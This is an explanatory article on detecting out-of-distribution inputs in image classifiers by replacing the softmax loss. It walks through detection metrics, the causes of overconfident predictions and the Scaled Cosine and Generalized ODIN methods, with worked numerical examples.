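# Replacing the softmax loss to detect out-of-distribution inputs without outlier data or extra tuning

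## The detection task and the four costs to be avoided

An image classifier, today usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, learns ten classes, including cats, ships and aeroplanes. Given a chest X-ray, it will still return one of the ten, because it can output only those classes, and it may assign that answer a high probability. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying such inputs. Unlike in-distribution (ID) inputs, OOD inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, and they usually show classes absent from that data.

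Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set the first standard tests for this task in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They worried that classifiers could fail silently. For example, a medical model might classify with high confidence a case it should pass to a doctor. The people who run a classifier can do little to prevent such cases because they have very little control over the input once the system is in use, as Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) point out in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*.

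### From an image to a loss

When a network classifies a photograph of a cat, the layers before the last turn the pixels into a feature, a vector x of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The last layer is linear. For each class k, it has a weight vector w and a bias b, and it computes a number called the logit, which is the inner product of w and x, plus b. To turn the logits into probabilities, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

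Suppose there are only three classes, cat, dog and ship, with logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities come to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. During training the true label is known, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. For a cat that is 0.17. Had the picture shown a dog, it would have been 2.17, and training would have pushed the weights harder. For an input with true class y among K classes, the whole calculation is

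$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j .$$

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined "softmax loss" as the combination of the final linear layer, the softmax function and the cross-entropy. Many programmers use the term without the linear layer, but the layer matters here because a new loss replaces all three parts and can change how the logits are computed from the feature as well as how training penalizes them. In *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, Macêdo and Ludermir (2021) show the replacement as two changed lines of code, one for the output layer and one for the loss.

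After training, the cross-entropy cannot be computed for a new image because the image has no label. A detector can use only the feature, the logits and the probabilities.

### A score and a threshold

A detector needs an OOD score, meaning a number computed for each input, and a threshold to compare it with. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score available, the largest of the softmax probabilities:

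$$s(x) = \max_k p_k(x), \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) \le \delta .$$

The cat photograph above scores 0.84, so with a threshold δ of 0.60 the system accepts it and reports "cat". If an image's highest class probability is 0.45, the system sends it to a person or to whatever fallback the application has. The score takes almost no extra computation because the classifier has already computed the probabilities.

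This baseline relies on how the scores rank inputs, so it can work even where the probabilities are badly wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average, though the images contained no digits. Even so, a randomly chosen real digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the name of the task, still described their baseline as "nontrivial to surpass".

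### How to measure detection and calibration

Raising the detection threshold rejects more OOD inputs, but also more ID inputs. A common way to compare detectors is to set each one's threshold so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs, then measure how many OOD inputs it rejects.

In an invented example, twenty ID test images have maximum probabilities of 0.41, 0.62, 0.68, 0.74, 0.79, 0.85, 0.88, 0.91, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, and five at 0.99. Accepting 95% of them means accepting nineteen, so the threshold can be anywhere between 0.41 and 0.62, say 0.60. Ten OOD images score 0.35, 0.45, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71, 0.77, 0.83, 0.90, and 0.92. The detector rejects the first four and wrongly accepts the other six.

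The share of OOD inputs flagged at this threshold, here 40%, is TNR@TPR95, the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate. The share missed, here 60%, is FPR95, the false positive rate at the same threshold. ID inputs count as the positives, so a false positive is an OOD input that the system accepted. The two rates always sum to 100%, and papers report one or the other. The threshold came from the ID scores alone, so someone deploying the classifier can set it with held-out images of the known classes, without having seen any OOD inputs.

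AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. In the example, the ID image scores higher in 168 of the 200 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 84%.

That sounds much better than missing six OOD images in ten, but both figures describe the same scores. Real results show the same gap. In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a DenseNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with the softmax loss and tested the baseline score on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The AUROC was 86.6%, but the TNR@TPR95 was only 32.2%. It helps to check which of the two a paper reports.

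Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector flags 40% of those 100 and 5% of the other 9,900. It then raises 495 false alarms and correctly flags 40 inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel were aware of this problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set.

Calibration is a separate matter, and it concerns ID inputs only. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with a hundred predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: if the network is well calibrated, about eighty of them should be right. To measure the departure from this ideal, they sort n predictions into M bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the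 gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Say 800 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.92, and the other 200 have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.50. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 5.4%. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), researchers prefer the ECE to an unweighted sum of the gaps between confidence and accuracy because the weights stop a nearly empty bin from dominating the result.

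A low ECE is no evidence of good detection. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and assigns a confidence of exactly 0.90 to every input has an ECE of zero, but its maximum probability is useless as an OOD score because every input gets the same score.

### The four conditions

Many methods detect OOD inputs better than the baseline does, but they tend to have other drawbacks. Macêdo and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version of the task, called seamless. A seamless method uses no outlier data, needs no hyperparameter tuning, classifies as fast and with as little energy as an ordinary network, and loses no classification accuracy. The softmax loss with the maximum-probability score trivially meets all four conditions. The question is how much better a replacement loss can do under the same restrictions.

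**No outlier data.** Some methods, such as outlier exposure, also train the network on images that belong to none of its classes. Someone has to collect these images, and Macêdo and Ludermir say that training with them takes twice the GPU memory. A more serious problem is that they may not resemble the outliers the network receives later. Shafaei and colleagues trained a plain binary classifier to separate one ID dataset from one outlier dataset. It was nearly perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset not used in training, where guessing would give 50%. This case is extreme because the classifier had no other information to use, but it shows how easily a detector can learn the particular outliers it was trained on.

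**No tuning.** A hyperparameter is a setting that the user must choose, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that detects OOD inputs best. This requires examples of OOD inputs. Deployers normally don't know what OOD inputs will arrive, and if they did, they could collect examples and train on them directly. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a longer version of the 2019 paper, note that even when OOD samples are available at design time, tuning on them fits the detector to that particular type of outlier.

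Researchers could ignore this for a long time because they had the test images at hand. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, criticized several earlier works for choosing hyperparameters on the test samples, and introduced separate validation images to avoid over-optimistic results. This is a clear improvement, although for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the benchmark's OOD validation images come from the same source as one of its test sets.

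The choice of tuning images can greatly affect a detector's performance. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned the same detectors on different substitutes for OOD data. One task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred other classes. VRA, a detector with three adjustable settings, had an AUROC of 71.8% after tuning on noise images and 85.7% after tuning on slightly perturbed CIFAR-10 images. A nearest-neighbour detector with one setting scored 89.6% in both cases. The risk from a poor choice of tuning images therefore seems to grow with the number of settings, and a single setting may do little harm if performance is not sensitive to it.

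Detectors can be tuned without OOD data. Mondal and colleagues hold back some of the known classes, train networks on the rest, and use the held-back classes as artificial outliers. The resulting detectors performed nearly as well as those tuned on the benchmark's own OOD images. But the procedure adds computation, because it used fifty different splits for CIFAR-10 and trained a separate network for each.

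Much depends, then, on what counts as tuning, and three kinds of quantity are easy to confuse:

- A fixed constant has one value for every dataset and network, and the deployer simply copies it. The entropic scale in IsoMax, a loss that computes logits from distances, is a constant equal to 10.
- A learned parameter gets its value from the ID training data, by the same gradient descent that sets the network's weights. Macêdo and Ludermir's loss has one, a number that multiplies all distances. It adds no extra training run.
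- A tuned hyperparameter gets its value from a search that the deployer must repeat for each new dataset or network. If it acts during training, every candidate value costs a full training run.

Even a fixed constant was tuned at some point, since its inventors tried other values before settling on one. "No tuning" is then an empirical claim that the chosen value also works on new data, and experiments can refute it. *Distinction Maximization Loss* (Macêdo, Zanchettin and Ludermir, 2022) presents a borderline case. After training, the method fits a temperature, a number that divides the logits, by minimizing the ECE on ID validation data, which takes a few seconds. The paper describes the method as free of hyperparameter tuning, which seems fair if the term means repeated training or access to OOD data, but less fair if it covers any search on held-out images.

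**No slower inference.** Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, two well-known detectors, preprocess each input by running the network forward, running a backward pass to compute a small change to the image, and running the changed image forward again. Macêdo and colleagues timed this in their 2019 paper with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. On a graphics processor, classification and scoring took 11.6 milliseconds, while the preprocessing alone took 39.2. On an ordinary processor, they took 18.1 and 242.4 milliseconds. A company trains a network a few times but may run it millions of times, so the added time at inference can easily outweigh a longer training run.

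Papers in this area often describe the alternative that takes less computation as a "deterministic" network, meaning one network and one forward pass per input instead of an average over several. This differs from the ordinary meaning, which is that the same input always gives the same output. Shafaei and colleagues tested one method that averaged five separately trained networks and another that averaged seven randomized passes through a single network.

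**No accuracy drop.** The system's main job is to classify ordinary inputs, and OOD inputs may be rare, so better detection isn't worth having if it makes classification worse. The 2019 definition allowed no drop in accuracy. Macêdo and Ludermir later set a numerical limit, under which a method passes if its accuracy is never more than one percent below that of the same network trained with the softmax loss. This rule is strict because a method fails if it exceeds the limit on even one combination of network and dataset.

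The one percent limit on lost accuracy is looser than it looks, at least if it means percentage points. The paper's softmax-trained DenseNet correctly classified 95.3% of CIFAR-10 test images. A replacement that reached 94.3% would meet the limit but make about a fifth more mistakes. On CIFAR-100, where the same type of network reached 77.2%, a one-point loss adds only about 4% to the errors.

The researchers who set these conditions also proposed the loss that satisfies them, and their list omits the need to train, or at least fine-tune, the network with any replacement loss. Macêdo and Ludermir reply that most real applications have their own data and require training anyway. That is reasonable for a hospital building a classifier from its own scans, but for someone who has downloaded a trained network and lacks the resources to retrain it, a post-hoc score computed from the existing network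 may be the only option.

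## Why softmax training gives confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Networks trained with the softmax loss are usually less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but often not by enough to tell them apart reliably. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. The network's highest class probability averaged 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on the house numbers of SVHN and 0.83 on blurred noise. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers, a measure known as FPR95.

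Researchers who replace the softmax loss have blamed confident answers to unfamiliar inputs on the growing size of the logits, the geometry of the linear layer and the low entropy of the probabilities. Researchers have proved that lengthening the logit vector raises confidence, and that many networks assign almost full confidence to one class when an input is scaled up far enough. The evidence for the geometric explanation consists of conflicting measurements. The entropy explanation is used to motivate a design, and there is little evidence that it describes what goes wrong in softmax training.

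### Training lengthens the logits

The logits for one image form a vector z, which has a length (the square root of the sum of the squared logits) and a direction. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, ask what happens when the length changes and the direction does not. Multiplying every logit by the same number s > 1 leaves their order alone, so the predicted class c stays the same. Its probability becomes

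$$p_c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{-s\,(z_c - z_j)}} .$$

The top logit is at least as large as every other logit, so increasing s can only shrink the terms in the sum and raise the top class's probability. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.67. Doubling the logits raises that to 0.87, and tripling them raises it to 0.95.

Doubling the logits cuts the cross-entropy loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first class is the true one, even though the network's answer was already right and does not change. If the second class is the true one, doubling raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. Gradient descent therefore tends to increase the magnitude of the logits for examples that the network classifies correctly, which late in training means nearly all examples.

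*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem about linear classifiers on data that a linear boundary can separate without error. Gradient descent slowly turns the weights towards the boundary with the widest margin, while the length of the weight vector grows without limit. It keeps growing because no finite weights minimize the loss, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Deep networks are not linear, and people usually train them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence. So the theorem explains why logits tend to grow, but it can't be used to predict how large they will be in a real network.

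Wei and colleagues trained a wide variant of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked the mean length of its logit vectors. The mean grew during training for both CIFAR-10 images and SVHN images, which the network never trained on. In the trained network, it was 12.80 for CIFAR-10 and 10.91 for SVHN.

Long logits don't necessarily cause poor detection, because detection depends on how inputs rank, and lengthening all logits by a common factor raises the confidence of ID and OOD inputs alike. With two classes, a common factor doesn't change the ranking by maximum probability, though with more classes it can change some comparisons. The ratio between the lengths is more informative, and the SVHN logits were 85% as long as the CIFAR-10 logits. When Wei and colleagues penalized length directly, both sets of logits became short and detection got worse. Length is also only a rough guide to confidence when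 the direction varies. Logits of (10, 10, 10) are much longer than (4, 2, 0), but they give each class a probability of one third.

Very large logits could also harm detection by pushing the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1 for many inputs, leaving the detector unable to rank them. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, looked for this effect in ResNets trained on five image datasets and found that it did not reduce their AUROC.

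### Inputs very far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence can also grow without further training, just because the input moves away from the data. Their result applies to networks built from linear layers and ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. This covers most standard image classifiers of the time, including those with convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

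Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, Vx + a. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input x multiplied by a growing number α eventually enters one region and never leaves it. There the logits are αVx + a, and the gap between the largest logit and every other one grows linearly with α, so the top probability tends to 1. The proof works for almost every starting input, provided that no region's matrix V has two identical rows, which would be very unlikely in a normally trained network.

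Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't prevent this. A temperature of 1,000 only means the input has to move about a thousand times further before the network is equally confident.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image can't be scaled up forever. To test whether the problem still occurs with images, they multiplied images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then moved the pixel values back into the permitted range, and the CIFAR-10 network still gave 99.9% of these images a confidence above 95%. Valid images with this problem are therefore easy to make, though a classifier may rarely receive one by accident.

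Pearce and colleagues think the theorem gives a misleading impression. Scaling up a training point is the most natural way to create an outlier in a two-dimensional plot, but not with images. It is unclear whether a handwritten digit with brighter pixels should even count as OOD. In practice, networks' responses to unfamiliar photographs are what matter, and the evidence on those goes against that impression.

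Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight image and text datasets. They measured how far each test set had shifted by training a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the small model could do this, the closer the tested network's predictions came, on average, to the best constant prediction it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that prediction gives each class the same probability. They traced the drift to features that shrink as they pass through the later layers, so the network's fixed biases increasingly determine the output.

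Both findings can be true, because the average can drift while many individual OOD inputs stay above the threshold, as the 0.80 average on SVHN shows. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network. When Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images to maximize confidence, the average reached 1.00 on all four networks they tested.

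The theorem therefore probably explains little of the error on ordinary test images. It is useful because it rules out a guarantee for any method that only rescales the outputs of a ReLU network. Changing the output layer can provide a guarantee. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class is enough. Hein and colleagues also proved that, unlike ReLU networks, radial basis function networks give every class nearly the same probability far from the data, because their outputs fade with distance from the training examples. This is encouraging for distance-based losses, but the result doesn't automatically apply to them. It concerns distances between inputs, whereas a replacement loss compares features, and the earlier layers may map a very strange image to a feature close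 to a familiar class.

### The geometry of the linear layer

Macêdo and colleagues object to the linear layer. A class's logit depends on how far the feature lies along that class's weight vector, so a feature can have a high logit without being near any training example.

Suppose two classes have weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no biases, and training features clustered around (3, 0) and (−3, 0). A feature at (3, 0) gives the first class a probability of 0.998. So does a feature at (3, 50), far from both clusters, because the second coordinate has no effect on the logits. A feature at (30, 0) gives the first class an even higher probability. Macêdo and colleagues call this dependence on direction anisotropy. They call a loss isotropic if its logits depend only on the feature's distances to class prototypes, which are learned vectors that represent the classes.

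There are two claims about why softmax training gives confident answers to unfamiliar inputs. The first is that the linear layer can give confident predictions for features far from the training clusters, which follows from the formula. The second, that softmax training gives features no incentive to gather around a class centre, is doubtful.

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho trained three types of network on seven image datasets with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training set. The training features of each class moved closer to their class mean. The class means became equal in length and spread out at equal angles, the weight vectors lined up with them, and the network's decision came close to choosing the nearest class mean. They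 called this pattern neural collapse. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) describes a proof that in a simplified model, under certain conditions, every optimum of the cross-entropy with weight decay has this form.

Softmax training also seems to arrange a network's weight vectors well for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues fixed the weight vectors of a small network in various positions and trained the rest of it on three kinds of handwritten digit. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but only networks with evenly spread vectors detected pictures of clothing as well as a network that learned its vectors freely.

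None of this determines where OOD features fall. Tight clusters leave more empty space around them, but a linear layer can still assign high confidence to much of that space. Maximum probability flags an OOD feature only if it lies closer to a boundary between classes than most ID features do, whereas a density-based score would flag it anywhere outside the clusters.

Pearce and colleagues used this difference to estimate how much of the error in OOD detection comes from the softmax. They trained a ResNet on each of five datasets, treated the other four as OOD, and compared two scores computed from the same features. The entropy of the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a density model fitted to the ID features reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gap mainly to OOD features landing in confident regions of the softmax, and the 7.4 points still missing from a perfect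 score to OOD features that overlap with ID features, which no score computed from those features could separate. The 7.4 points may overstate the overlap, since they include any error in the density model. The split also varied with the training data. The softmax accounted for 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, compared with 2.0 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

If these estimates are roughly right, a better way of using the same features would remove less than half of the error on average. A replacement loss may remove more because it also changes the features the network learns.

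It is less clear whether a replacement loss should aim for tighter clusters. According to *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), compact, well-separated classes generally help detection by reducing overlap with OOD features. But *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that detection got worse with center loss, an added penalty that pulls features towards their class centres. Center loss keeps the linear layer, however, so Macêdo and colleagues would still call the combination anisotropic. Their own experiment with a DenseNet trained on SVHN supports their view more directly. Replacing the linear layer with distances, with no other change, improved detection on every OOD dataset they tried.

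### Low entropy and the maximum entropy principle

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

The entropy of the predicted probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. Macêdo and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the true class's probability approaches 1, which drives the entropy towards zero. This largely restates the argument about length, since scaling up the logits also lowers the entropy. For example, doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) lowers it from 0.83 to 0.44.

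They add an appeal to the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes formulated in 1957. Under this principle, someone who must assign probabilities with limited information should choose the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what they know. Suppose we know only that a die's rolls average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Of the many distributions with that average, the one with the highest entropy rises smoothly from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six. Choosing it avoids assuming anything else about the die.

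Macêdo and colleagues conclude from this that a classifier's probabilities should be as underconfident as possible while still matching the correct predictions. But the result of applying the principle depends on what we count as known. If the only requirement is that the right class come first, then with ten classes its probability can be barely above 0.10, and the entropy can be almost 2.30, the maximum. Suppose we also know that the classifier is right on 95% of images of a certain kind. Under the principle, the predicted class then gets a probability of 0.95 and the other nine share the remaining 0.05 equally. This prediction is well calibrated, but its entropy is only 0.31, so it is far from the least confident one possible.

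The maximum entropy principle can even lead to the softmax. By a standard result in statistics, when the features are fixed, the softmax classifier that minimizes the cross-entropy has the highest entropy of all classifiers whose predictions reproduce the total of the features in each class. So it is hard to see how the softmax loss itself could violate the principle.

Macêdo and colleagues respond on calibration by questioning what calibrated probabilities mean when nobody knows how often OOD inputs will arrive. A confidence of 0.95 is indeed too high if a fifth of the inputs belong to no known class. But this justifies lowering confidence by an amount that depends on the share of OOD inputs, not lowering it as far as possible. High entropy on every input also doesn't help a detector tell OOD inputs from those in known classes.

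They call the principle a "theoretical motivation" and say that their loss neither computes entropy during training nor provably maximizes it, so the case for high entropy has to rest on experiments. In their tests on SVHN, detection improved and the entropy of the final probabilities rose as they increased the entropic scale, a constant that multiplies the logits only during training. But when they trained without the scale and changed the temperature afterwards, detection was worse than when they trained with it. At least part of the gain must therefore come from what the network learns, not just from less confident probabilities.

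## Output layers that compare angles: Scaled Cosine and Generalized ODIN

In the earlier two-class example, the linear layer was as confident about a feature at (3, 50) as about one at (3, 0). An output layer that compares directions would score them differently. The cosine of the angle between the feature and the weight vector (1, 0) is 1 for (3, 0) but 0.06 for (3, 50), so a threshold on the cosine would flag (3, 50) as an outlier.

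Face-recognition researchers were already training networks on cosines. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) applied the idea to OOD detection. Its method, Scaled Cosine, changes only the output layer.

### How Scaled Cosine works

Let f be the feature, and let x now stand for the input image. For each class k with weight vector w, the output layer computes

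$$\cos\theta_k = \frac{w_k \cdot f}{\|w_k\|\,\|f\|} .$$

There is no bias, and dividing by the two lengths leaves only the angle.

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for the softmax. With ten classes, even in the best case, where the true class has a cosine of 1 and the other nine have −1, the softmax gives the true class a probability of only 0.45. With a hundred classes, it gives 0.07. The cross-entropy would therefore stay high even for an image that the network classifies perfectly. Multiplying the cosines by a scale s solves this. If the true class has a cosine of 0.8 and the other nine have 0.3, its probability is 0.15 without a scale and 0.997 with a scale of 16.

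A fixed scale would have to suit the dataset. Techapanurak and colleagues tried four values with a wide ResNet, using resized photographs from TinyImageNet as the OOD images. A scale of 32 was best for CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 96.5%, and 64 was best for CIFAR-100, with 95.7%. A scale of 128 still gave 94.8% on CIFAR-100 but only 62.0% on CIFAR-10. So they let the network predict a scale for each image:

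$$s = \exp\bigl(\mathrm{BN}(w_s \cdot f + b_s)\bigr) .$$

The vector w_s and the number b_s are learned parameters. BN is batch normalization, which standardizes a number across a batch of training images, then multiplies it by one learned number and adds another. The exponential keeps the scale s positive. Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy, with s cos θ as the logits.

The OOD score is the largest cosine, without the scale s. Because s multiplies every logit equally, it changes the confidence but never the predicted class. Part of the growth in confidence that would inflate the logits of an ordinary softmax layer can therefore go into s, which doesn't enter the score.

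Techapanurak and colleagues also exempted the last layer from weight decay. The length of a class's weight vector cancels out of its cosine, so shrinking the vector doesn't change the network's output. It still affects training, because the gradient of the cosine is inversely proportional to that length, and each update turns a short vector further than a long one. The case for the exemption is empirical. In the TinyImageNet test, it raised the AUROC from 95.2% to 97.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 91.3% to 95.8% for CIFAR-100.

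The features of a ResNet have no negative coordinates, so they all lie in one corner of the space. Face-recognition networks add another linear layer to spread them out. Adding this layer made OOD detection worse, and this difference from face recognition is harder to explain.

### Results for Scaled Cosine

With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Scaled Cosine detected SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 99.1%, compared with 90.3% for the softmax loss and maximum probability. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 96.9% and 77.4%. The gains were smaller on food photographs, where the AUROC rose from 89.9% to 94.0% for CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 90.8% for CIFAR-100.

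The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far features lie from the class means, came close to these results or slightly exceeded them on several datasets when Techapanurak and colleagues tuned it on the same kind of OOD images they tested it on. It became unreliable when they tuned it on other kinds, a problem Scaled Cosine avoids because it has no settings to tune on OOD images. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC on SVHN fell from 98.9% to an average of 82.9%.

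Scaled Cosine also needs only one forward pass, and the DenseNet took 0.08 seconds to process 128 images. It meets all the seamless conditions except the one on accuracy, because it lost more than a point on CIFAR-100. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest using a second, ordinary network for classification if the lost accuracy matters, but running two networks would remove the speed advantage.

Techapanurak and Okatani, two of the cosine method's inventors, later tested it on a harder task. In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021), they trained a ResNet-50 on twenty dog breeds and tested whether it could flag five others. The cosine method raised the AUROC from 61.1% to 68.8% with training from scratch, and from 88.7% to 94.1% with a network pretrained on ImageNet. The second pair of figures overstates how well both methods detect unknown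 breeds, because ImageNet contains many dog breeds, including some of those treated as unknown. On a food dataset split into known and unknown dishes, the cosine method gained only about one point.

### Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, arrived at almost the same output layer from an argument about probability. An ordinary classifier assumes that every input is ID. Writing d_in for the event that an input really is ID, its output is a conditional probability, which is a quotient:

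$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)} .$$

Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 0.10 probability of being ID and a 0.09 probability of being both ID and a cat. The classifier's confidence in "cat" is then 0.09/0.10, or 0.90. Dividing two low probabilities has produced a high confidence, even though the image is probably not ID.

Hsu and colleagues therefore build each logit as a quotient, h_k(x)/g(x), hoping that the numerator will behave like the joint probability and the divisor like the probability of being ID. The divisor is the same for all classes. It comes from the feature through a linear layer, batch normalization and a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The numerator has three variants:

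- The inner-product variant uses the ordinary logit, w_k · f + b_k.
- The Euclidean variant uses the negative squared distance, −‖f − w_k‖², so the weight vector serves as a class prototype.
- The cosine variant uses cos θ_k.

The OOD score is the largest h_k(x), or alternatively g(x). As in Scaled Cosine, the weights in h are exempt from weight decay.

Training uses no OOD images, so it doesn't directly teach the network to separate the two probabilities. Hsu and colleagues argue that the network should still learn to do so, though they acknowledge that this is only a tendency. Training can lower the loss by raising h or lowering g. Where training examples are sparse, h is hard to raise, so training should lower g instead.

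Hsu and colleagues' own results count against reading g as the probability of being ID. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 with the cosine variant, g had an AUROC of between 36% and 54% on six OOD datasets of real images, which is about chance or worse. The largest cosine reached 92% to 94% on the same images. Hsu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because heavy dropout (randomly zeroing most of the feature during training) raised g's AUROC to between 74% and 90%, though it lowered the cosine's to between 86% and 88%. The quotient seems to work well even where its probabilistic interpretation fails.

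The cosine variant is also very close to Scaled Cosine. If u is the input to the sigmoid and g is its output, dividing by g multiplies by 1 + e^(−u), whereas Scaled Cosine multiplies by e^u. The network can learn either sign of u, so the only real difference is the added 1.

### How much of the gain comes from the angle

Hsu and colleagues also trained each variant without the divisor. The table gives the average AUROC over the same six OOD datasets for a ResNet-34 with unmodified input images.

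| Numerator | CIFAR-10, no divisor | CIFAR-10, with divisor | CIFAR-100, no divisor | CIFAR-100, with divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 89.8% | 98.0% | 76.6% | 82.6% |
| Euclidean | 92.6% | 97.7% | 74.3% | 93.5% |
| Cosine | 75.1% | 97.3% | 62.2% | 92.5% |

Cosines alone did much worse than the ordinary softmax loss, which is the inner-product variant without a divisor. With the divisor, all three variants did about equally well on CIFAR-10, so the angle seems to matter little with ten classes. Techapanurak and colleagues similarly found, to their surprise, that multiplying ordinary logits by a predicted scale raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet from 89.2% to 95.7%, slightly higher than cosines achieved with the same scale and weight decay.

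With a hundred classes, the numerator mattered more, and the cosine variant beat the inner product by ten points. But the Euclidean variant did at least as well as the cosine, so this is better evidence for replacing the inner product than for using angles. Hsu and colleagues preferred the cosine variant because it was the most robust when they varied the number of classes and training images.

### The input perturbation and its cost

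The full version of Generalized ODIN also keeps ODIN's preprocessing step:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(-\nabla_x S(x)\bigr) .$$

Input preprocessing moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score S. This can help because the scores of ID images tend to rise more than those of OOD images. ODIN tuned ε on OOD images, whereas Hsu and colleagues try six values and keep the one that gives held-out ID images the highest total score. Their method needs no OOD data, but it doesn't check whether the scores of OOD images rise just as much.

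With this step, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 flagged 94.0% of SVHN images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, compared with 40.5% for the baseline. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 77.0% and 18.9%. The perturbation accounts for only part of these gains. For the ResNet-34 with the cosine variant, it raised the average AUROC on the six datasets from 92.5% to 95.0% for CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 97.3% to 97.1% for CIFAR-10.

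Generalized ODIN uses no outlier data but fails to meet the other three seamless conditions, at least on a strict reading. The perturbation slows inference and requires a search on held-out images, though not retraining, and the new output layer slightly lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100. Leaving out the perturbation removes the first two problems and barely reduces detection performance, at least for CIFAR-10.

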